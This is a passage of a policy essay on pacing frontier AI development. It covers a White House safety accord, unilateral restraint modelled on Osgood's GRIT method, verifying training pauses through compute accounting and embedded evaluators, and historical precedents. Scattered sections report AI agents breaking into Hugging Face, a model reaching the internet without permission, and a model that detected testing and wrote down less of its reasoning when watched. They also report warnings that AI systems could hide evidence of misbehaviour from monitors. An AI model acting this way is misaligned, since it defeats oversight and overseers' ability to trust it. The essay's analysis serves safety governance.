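The first layer is a set of internal controls during training and deployment that cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the risk of a model breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

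None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so the Accord is an agreement about safety practices rather than restraint.

The AI accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding." National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and creates no government certification. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they should test. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could claim to meet the same commitment after very different examinations. A company that falsely told its customers it had complied might face a deception claim, but it could avoid that by announcing it was leaving the accord.

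Another weakness is that the accord leaves out some developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

The Accord still has some value. It gives others a public commitment to which they can hold Meta and xAI, whose leaders had said less than Amodei or Altman about accepting outside scrutiny. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways and welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. People who want a law will find that praise less reassuring, since self-regulation might never lead to one.

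### When a pact leads to a law and when it replaces one

In 2023, OpenAI described a sensible order in which companies would first voluntarily adopt some of what an international authority might later require, and individual countries would then put those requirements into effect. A private or voluntary arrangement can help by showing which tests work and what they cost. It also weakens the objection that the rules are impractical, because several companies would already be following them.

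A private agreement is more likely to lead to a law if it has an end date and its members publish what they learn. Members should also lobby for a law that includes at least the same terms. If the agreement has no end date and its members tell legislators that it makes a law unnecessary, they are using it as a replacement for one. Members who object only to particular clauses in a bill may be acting in good faith, provided they propose better ones.

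A weak law can also replace a stronger one. Companies could accept mild federal rules in exchange for preemption, which would stop states from passing stricter rules. Amodei rejects that bargain for most areas of frontier safety. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with that law. thezvi, who criticizes much of Amodei's strategy, strongly agrees on both points and would allow preemption only of the specific things a federal law already covers.

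The Accord could remain a private agreement or become law. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but they set no date. Amodei has since asked for compulsory versions of the Accord's outside assessments, so Anthropic, at least, is treating it as a first step toward regulation.

A federal law may have a better chance when a Congress with a Democratic majority meets in January, though Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. A bill that made only the four layers compulsory would be an easy first test of the signatories, because it would not slow anyone down and each of them has already promised to do what it would require. A company that opposed it would need a very good objection to its wording.

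## Holding back alone and watching how rivals respond

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He was asking for a unilateral gesture, a sacrifice a company makes by holding back before its rivals have promised anything. A company can do this without an antitrust waiver or a vote in Congress. It can give up a little for a limited time, watch what its rivals do, and then decide whether to give up more.

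### Osgood's rules

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for this during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that the United States make a series of small concessions to the Soviet Union and enlarge them if the Soviets responded. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

1. Declare the general aim before taking the first step.
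2. Announce each step in advance, including what it is and when it will happen.
3. Invite the other side to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Take the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.
5. Continue for some time without a response, since a suspicious rival may need to see several steps before it believes any of them.
6. Choose steps that the other side can see and is unlikely to misread.
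7. Keep enough strength to recover if the other side takes advantage. If it does, respond firmly enough to restore the earlier position and no further.
8. Vary the steps, so that they don't all weaken the same area.
9. Make later steps larger as the other side reciprocates.

A company that follows Osgood's method starts holding back before its rivals do, rather than waiting for them to sign, as it would under a conditional commitment. In tit for tat, each player copies the other's last move, so two players who are already racing will go on racing. Osgood's method gives one of them a way to break the pattern at limited risk.

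The seventh rule limits the size of the first step. A developer that is seven weeks ahead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, but a six-month pause would be more than three times as long as its lead.

### Evidence from experiments and the Cold War

In a 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold compared Osgood's rules with experimental results, mostly from laboratory games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that the research supported the method. People tended to cooperate more with a player who announced cooperative moves and then carried them out. But most participants were students playing for small stakes, with no shareholders or competitors to worry about.

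President Kennedy tried something close to this method on June 10, 1963, when he announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced what followed. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. The United States then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations. Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and on June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. They and Britain signed a test ban treaty on August 5.

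Etzioni noted that the first steps required little sacrifice. The United States had recently finished a large series of tests, and the Soviet bombers were probably due for retirement anyway. Kennedy's gesture probably helped the test ban talks, but it was not the only cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy's speech, and he announced in that speech that they had already agreed to hold the talks.

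The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not tests underground. Both countries continued underground testing for decades. A halt to AI training is more like a halt to underground tests, because rivals cannot easily see it.

The Soviet Union gave up more in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, but the Reagan administration never joined it. American officials argued that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States carried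 out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

The third of those reasons suggests that the two governments were not in an assurance game, since a country that needs to test regardless of what its rival does will not stop because its rival has. Still, the moratorium had some effect on people outside the administration. American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in 1986, which weakened the argument about verification, and the House of Representatives voted that year for a conditional halt to most American tests. When Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, Congress passed a temporary American one within a year. Similarly, if an AI developer holds back alone, its rivals might ignore the decision while legislators and the rivals' own employees take it seriously.

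### Restraint before and after an incident

A company that stops because something has gone wrong may only be limiting the damage, and would probably have stopped even with no rivals and no interest in mutual limits. Stopping before any incident shows more willingness to give something up, though outsiders can seldom be sure why a company stopped.

The earliest well-known example of voluntary restraint came from OpenAI and applied only to releasing a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduate students had built a copy, and the software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger model.

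More companies adopted policies like Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023, which set out the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined later, and twelve have published one, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's example may have helped, but governments were also asking for these policies.

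Companies can also copy rivals that weaken their safety commitments. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic, which had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, has since withdrawn that promise.

In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Despite the restriction, an unauthorized group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

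OpenAI's pauses were mostly forced. In August, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks. 80,000 Hours calls the decision expensive and admirable but adds that outside testers still could not tell whether Astra was safe. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, but OpenAI still released it. The company paused training again in September after another model reached the internet without permission. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

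Anthropic's training delay is harder to classify. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one caused it, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he will extend it if needed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumors that the company had found a way to defeat encryption, which Anthropic has not confirmed and some experts dismiss. On the public evidence, the delay was a choice. Anthropic separately held back general releases because of a specific weakness. Amodei said the company's filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

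### What the other companies did in the same weeks

Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, on April 8, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos. During OpenAI's difficulties in August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. Meta has also held back a Muse launch. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay on September 15 while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

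Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and restricted initial access to it. But Google then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, after Anthropic had decided to delay its next training run.

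| Gesture | Chosen or forced | Cost to the company | What rivals did next | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, 2019 | Chosen | Small, since it had no product to sell | Others built or released similar models | Whether an earlier release would have done harm |
| Anthropic publishes a scaling policy, 2023 | Chosen | Possible delays to later models | OpenAI, Google, Meta and others published policies | How much was imitation and how much government pressure |
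| Anthropic restricts Mythos, February to June 2026 | Chosen, because of the model's abilities | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Meta released Muse Spark | Whether any rival changed its plans |
| OpenAI pauses its biggest training run, August | Largely forced | A few weeks of training | Meta and xAI released models | Whether OpenAI would have paused without the break-in |
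| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, September | Chosen | Loss of privacy, but no loss of speed | OpenAI accepted the same term that day | Whether either company would accept a limit on speed |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Forced | Lost training time and an October launch | Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Google released four Gemini 4 models | Whether rivals sped up to take advantage |
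| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Apparently chosen | At least six weeks, with more than 100 further staff moving to safety work | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence hours later | Whether anyone will match the delay |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period, November | Chosen | Two weeks of research use for each new frontier model | No known match in the first days | Whether rivals will adopt one |

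Developers have copied rivals' measures that didn't slow them down, such as publishing policies and using evaluators, but there is no clear case of one delaying training because another had. This is consistent with both Osgood's view that reciprocation begins with small steps and the suspicion that companies won't copy restraint.

The releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they look. Companies plan launches months ahead, so a model released two weeks after a rival held back was almost certainly nearly finished by then. A better test is what a company does with plans it can still change, such as when to start its next large training run or what position to take on a waiting period.

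### How much time the gestures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much Anthropic's two recent steps and Amodei's proposed law would delay dangerous AI (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimates cover two milestones. The first is a system that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later one is a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

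| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Legal waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from the group's AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts from the forecasters' best guesses about progress without any policy, then estimates how a policy would change it. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the legal waiting period have wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. He thinks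 the AI Futures Model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

Anthropic's six-week postponement causes only a few days of delay, mainly because it affects one stage of one model while other research continues. The postponed stage is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, and the company can keep improving its methods and existing models while it waits. A waiting period causes more total delay because it interrupts development each time a new model is ready to help build the next. The 60–90 day waiting period is roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's and causes about four to five times as much delay.

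The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI is about to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project says a waiting period has larger effects if that happens quickly. Forecasters disagree about the speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, though he thinks it could well happen.

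Anthropic's rule also binds only Anthropic. If a close rival used its new models for research immediately, it might reach both milestones first, and the world would gain less than two weeks on one and four weeks on the other. Chinese laboratories are less of a worry because they learn from American models. According to ChinaTalk, their distance from the leaders might hardly change even if American companies held finished models back for six extra months.

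### Whether the delay or the signal matters more

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, while Lifland puts the gain at two or three days, but they are measuring different things. Launching its next model six weeks late could be a large concession for Anthropic, which may lose customers to a competitor, but it may delay dangerous capabilities only slightly.

The delay also gives Anthropic time for work whose benefits may outlast the delay. Besides moving staff to safety work, the company is training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News. If this makes the next model much harder to steal or misuse, it could be worth more than a few days of extra time. But Anthropic could have done much of this work without delaying the model, so only some of the benefit comes from the delay.

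Most of the remaining value must come from how others respond. The legal waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about 60 days. If Anthropic's announcement raised the chance of such a law by five percentage points, it would add about three days of expected delay (treating the medians as averages), roughly as much as Anthropic's own postponement. A larger effect on Congress, or one rival matching the delay, would easily outweigh the direct effect of the postponement.

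How much a rival should learn from a gesture depends on how likely a company unwilling to keep to a mutual limit would be to make it too. Suppose a rival thinks it 50 percent likely that Anthropic would keep to such a limit, and that a willing company would announce a delay like this 80 percent of the time. If an unwilling company would do the same 40 percent of the time for the publicity, the rival should now be 67 percent confident, which only just reaches the threshold for holding back in the earlier assurance game. If the delay required so large a sacrifice that an unwilling company would announce it only 10 percent of the time, the rival's confidence should rise to 89 percent. If an unwilling company would announce it 70 percent of the time, the rival's confidence should rise only to 53 percent.

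By this standard Anthropic's delay is a modest signal. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to be very costly. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages anyway. Another, defending the company, pointed out that OpenAI had also lost about six weeks to safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground to its rivals than the length of the delay suggests. Nolan reports that more than 100 further employees, including several senior leaders, are moving out of model-building teams, which would be harder to fake for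 long.

Rivals can also learn about the danger from a gesture. The New Indian Express cites the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a laggard stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. OpenAI's forced pauses may therefore be useful if it tells its rivals what went wrong, even though the pauses reveal little about its goodwill. Anthropic's delay followed no incident, so rivals can learn more from it about the company's intentions than about any new danger.

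### Making the next gesture easier to answer

Anthropic followed some of Osgood's rules. Amodei had declared the general aim in September, the company could bear the first steps, and the 14-day rule and the training delay are different kinds of restraint. But the company first disclosed the delay in October, among the risk factors in its share prospectus. That was before the training run would have started, but Anthropic was warning investors, not inviting rivals to respond. The November essay was addressed mainly to legislators. Amodei hoped that Anthropic's steps would be useful to others, but he did not ask Google or xAI to match any of them. Outsiders also could not easily confirm the training run's original start date.

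The waiting period would be a better basis for a series of gestures, because Anthropic could lengthen it in small steps. Anthropic could announce that it will keep a 14-day wait for the next six months whatever happens, move to 30 days once any two rivals have adopted 14, and move to 60 once they have adopted 30. Each company would decide for itself, but lawyers would need to check that the published schedule did not look like an offer to collude. If a rival used the two weeks to pull far ahead, Anthropic could return to its old practice after the six months and explain why.

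Before holding back, Anthropic should decide what would count as a response and how long to wait for one. If a rival matches the step, a larger one is worth trying. If a rival speeds up because it is confident that Anthropic is holding back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, further gestures would only encourage it to do so again. Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because the rival may not have believed the gesture, may have thought it too small to matter, or may want to race whatever anyone else does. Anthropic could then publicly ask the rival which step it would match. If the rival doesn't answer that either, Anthropic would do better to push for a law than to extend its delay.

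## Making restraint verifiable to competitors

A rival that wanted to match Anthropic's training delay would have had to take Anthropic's word that the delay was real. If companies race only because they distrust one another, restraint that rivals cannot see gives a company some time for its own safety work but has little effect on anyone else.

The duty to seek mutual restraint requires a company to try to change what its rivals do, so the company also has a duty to make its own restraint verifiable. Fairness supports this duty too. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same, so it should offer its rivals the kind of proof it would demand from them.

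Proof of a pause is more convincing when a fake pause is less likely to produce it. Suppose a rival thinks it 50 percent likely that a company has really paused, and expects the company to announce a pause either way. The announcement then gives the rival no reason to change its estimate. Now suppose an inspector would confirm a real pause 90 percent of the time and a fake one 10 percent of the time. Confirmation raises the rival's confidence to 90 percent. But if the company controls what the inspector sees, and a fake pause would fool the inspector half the time, confirmation raises it only to 64 percent, just short of the two-thirds needed in the earlier assurance game.

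In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that a company is restraining itself would only encourage rivals to race, so the company may have good reason to keep that proof from them. It should still show the proof to a regulator or an independent evaluator, because nobody can enforce a limit on all developers without a way to check each of them.

The idea that AI developers should make claims others can check goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many colleagues. They thought ethical principles were not enough to hold developers to account and asked for verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. Their proposals included third-party audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

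### The delay that outsiders could not see

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the new one in January, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin.

The best public evidence for the delay is Anthropic's October prospectus, which mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month." A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, believes that the schedule changed in some way. But the statement would also be true if Anthropic had postponed the run from a date it was never likely to meet.

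Anthropic could have made the delay much easier to check by giving its training schedule to an outside evaluator in advance. The evaluator could later have confirmed the original date and reported whether the run had begun. METR was already examining the company's internal data that autumn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's public report gave the months in which three unreleased models finished training, the last of them in September and October. Outsiders can evidently see and publish dates of this kind.

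### What a company would have to show

To show that a training run has not started, a company could let an inspector examine its job schedules, chip use and electricity use. A frontier run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to hide from an inspector with full access. Electricity use alone proves little, because chips that serve customers also draw power. The company could still deceive the inspector by renting chips elsewhere, splitting the run into pieces or calling its first weeks an experiment. It could also keep training an existing model and truthfully say that it had not started a new one.

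A company can more easily mislead competitors by claiming that it has moved computing power to safety work. Suppose it doubles its computing power from 100 units to 200 and raises the share for safety from 10 percent to 20. It can say that it has quadrupled its safety work, but the computing power it uses for everything else has also risen, from 90 units to 160. An inspector therefore needs totals as well as shares. The inspector should also read a sample of the projects, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as alignment while also making the model better at research.

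Anthropic promises not to use a new model to build the next one for the first 14 days, and this kind of claim is the hardest to prove. An inspector could compare a log of every job that used the model with a list of the projects behind those jobs. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies for the exemption for safety work, but Tech Trenches found nothing in his essay about anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log. A company could evade the rule by stretching the exemption, or by using a slightly earlier version of the model that the rule doesn't cover.

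The logs may be unreliable. METR reported in October that two testers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found new weaknesses. A similar test at Anthropic in March also found several. METR has warned that AI systems could hide evidence of their own misbehavior, and it wants companies to protect monitoring tools as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

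### Accounting for computing power

Computing-power accounting requires a company to show that permitted activities explain all of its large-scale use of AI chips, so inspectors don't have to search for one forbidden training run, which they can easily miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds its framework on this method. A company or government declares what it is doing, inspectors check the declaration, and violations can lead to enforcement. Inspectors could try to account for electricity or algorithms instead, but tracking computing power is less intrusive.

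In an example with invented numbers, a company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose its records attribute 210 million of them to serving customers, permitted research and maintenance. The missing 6 million are less than 3 percent of the total. But if each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, they are enough for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, the size at which Anthropic's proposed rules for developers begin to apply. A run 50 times larger would need 300 million chip-hours, more than the company has. Rough accounts could therefore rule out an enormous secret run, but a smaller one could be mistaken for ordinary bookkeeping errors.

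The accounts are also useless if the company has chips that it never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore separates the problem of locating AI computing power from that of checking that known computing power is not being used for a large training run. It adds a third problem, verifying that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Inspectors could compare an American company's declared chip count with the sales records of chipmakers and cloud providers. Chips in another country would be harder to count without that government's help.

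*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, so that if a cheat defeats one, another could still catch them. Three rely on security features built into chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three rely on people, including protected whistleblowers. Much of the hardware does not exist yet, or no one has seriously tried to defeat it. But interviews and inspections of records can begin now, as METR's work inside Anthropic shows, so the state of the hardware does not excuse a developer from offering some proof.

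### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. These evaluators could read schedules and logs that outsiders never see and talk to the people who run the training.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time, which weakens their conclusions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. "Employee-like" access is only slightly clearer, since a company's employees do not all have the same access.

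Anthropic set four requirements for its evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They need expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can fail when a model only pretends to be aligned. They must be independent, owning no shares in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally. Their access must extend to training and safeguards, and they must be free to publish.

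Like Amodei, Anthropic compares AI evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that bank supervisors work for a public authority with the legal power to punish the bank, while AI evaluators have access only because the company allows it.

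Scale is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," whereas big banks have teams of resident examiners. He is right about a general audit, but six people could probably check whether one training run has begun, which is a much smaller job.

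Anthropic announced its arrangements on October 15, and OpenAI followed on November 16. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six staff | Risks, incidents and company practices, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
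| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six staff for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
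| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

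ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessors can see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This falls well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

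OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, which is a reasonable defense of a pilot. Zvi points out a more serious problem, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI announced another training pause, its assessors would have no clear mandate to confirm it.

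OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise." According to Zvi, the company's stated reason for the firings involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees may now be more reluctant to talk to assessors.

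Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have promised less. The White House Accord calls only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator," as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor who visited once a year and never saw a training schedule could satisfy it.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies have given it free use of their models. Accenture is less independent, since Anthropic will pay for its work as an evaluator and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no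 other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so either could replace a strict one with a more agreeable one. This would be harder to do quietly if evaluators had longer appointments and the companies had to publish their reasons for ending one early. A rival that distrusts the choice could nominate its own evaluator, and a company that wants others to believe it is exercising restraint has good reason to accept a competent nominee.

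METR has already shown that an outside evaluator can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company it reviews. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe AI had sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its later review, METR estimated the company's October pace at about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic may still have been right in August. METR's review was separate from the embedded program, but a mutual limit would need this kind of check.

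### What a company may keep secret

Anthropic removed most of the argument for one of the main conclusions in METR's report, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, so readers cannot follow all of METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment more than they ideally would, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, because a company that explained how it had doubled its speed would make the race worse, even if its aim was openness.

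That reason applies much more to methods than to compliance. A rival needs to know whether a training run began before an agreed date, whether the chip accounts balance and whether anyone broke the waiting period, but not the model's architecture or why research sped up. Even sharing dates requires some care under antitrust law, so an evaluator could give the full schedule to a regulator and tell rivals only whether the company had complied.

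Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other developers, although it is willing to share details case by case when the stakes justify it. METR works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it a plausible judge for both companies but also means that one company's secrets could reach the other through it. To prevent this, Anthropic walls off the embedded team, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

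Security limits an evaluator's access more strictly, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model without paying to build it and could undo years of restraint. An evaluator should therefore run tests on the developer's own computers and never hold a copy of the weights. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organization sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the strictest level even among its own staff. METR still had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

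A company can abuse any of these reasons for secrecy, and its evaluator may be unable to prove the abuse without revealing the secret. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions helps, but it leaves rivals to decide whom to believe. They could settle such a dispute by agreeing on a second evaluator, who would read the unredacted report and announce only whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions.

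## Earlier firms and scientists who asked for rules on their own field

Firms and scientists have asked for limits on their own work since at least the 1860s, often while continuing to compete. The seven cases below are an unrepresentative sample, because people remember requests that led to famous treaties and forget those that led nowhere. Suppose 100 firms asked for rules and 10 got them. If historians wrote about eight of the successes and two of the failures, readers would see an 80 percent success rate when the real one was 10 percent. These cases can show how a request came to succeed or fail, but not how often requests succeed.

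### The Staffordshire potteries

Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours, according to Karl Marx's *Capital*. Henry Bruce, the minister in charge of the resulting bill, described the petition to Parliament in 1864, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. The employers wrote that the work stunted children's growth, made them ill and kept them ignorant. They said manufacturers could not prevent this by agreement, because only some would consent.

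Marx dates the petition to early 1863, but it may be older. Bruce says the employers asked for a commission of inquiry, and Hansard shows that the commission delivered its first report in June 1863.

Meanwhile, the potteries kept employing children, including about 4,500 between eight and twelve years old. These children generally worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best employers and sometimes 14 under the worst.

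Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864, limiting children under thirteen to about half a day's work and requiring them to attend school. The bill gave firms time to adjust, for example by letting them keep twelve-year-olds on the longer hours allowed for teenagers for the first two and a half years. The request had several advantages. The commission had confirmed the harm, similar laws had worked in textile mills for decades, and potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle already used machines for some of the children's tasks.

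Many employers disliked the half-time system and asked for different terms. William Copeland, a member of Parliament and pottery manufacturer, wanted to ban work before age ten and allow seven and a half hours a day after that. His proposal was stricter than the bill on age but looser on hours, so it looks more like an honest disagreement than an attempt to escape regulation.

The pottery firms' petition to Parliament for limits on children's working hours is the closest precedent for a developer that asks for a law while it continues to race. Parliament listened to the firms without first requiring them to cut children's hours on their own. But the petition may not have caused the law. The bill also covered other trades, such as the making of matches, so Parliament might well have regulated the potteries anyway.

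### DuPont and the ozone layer

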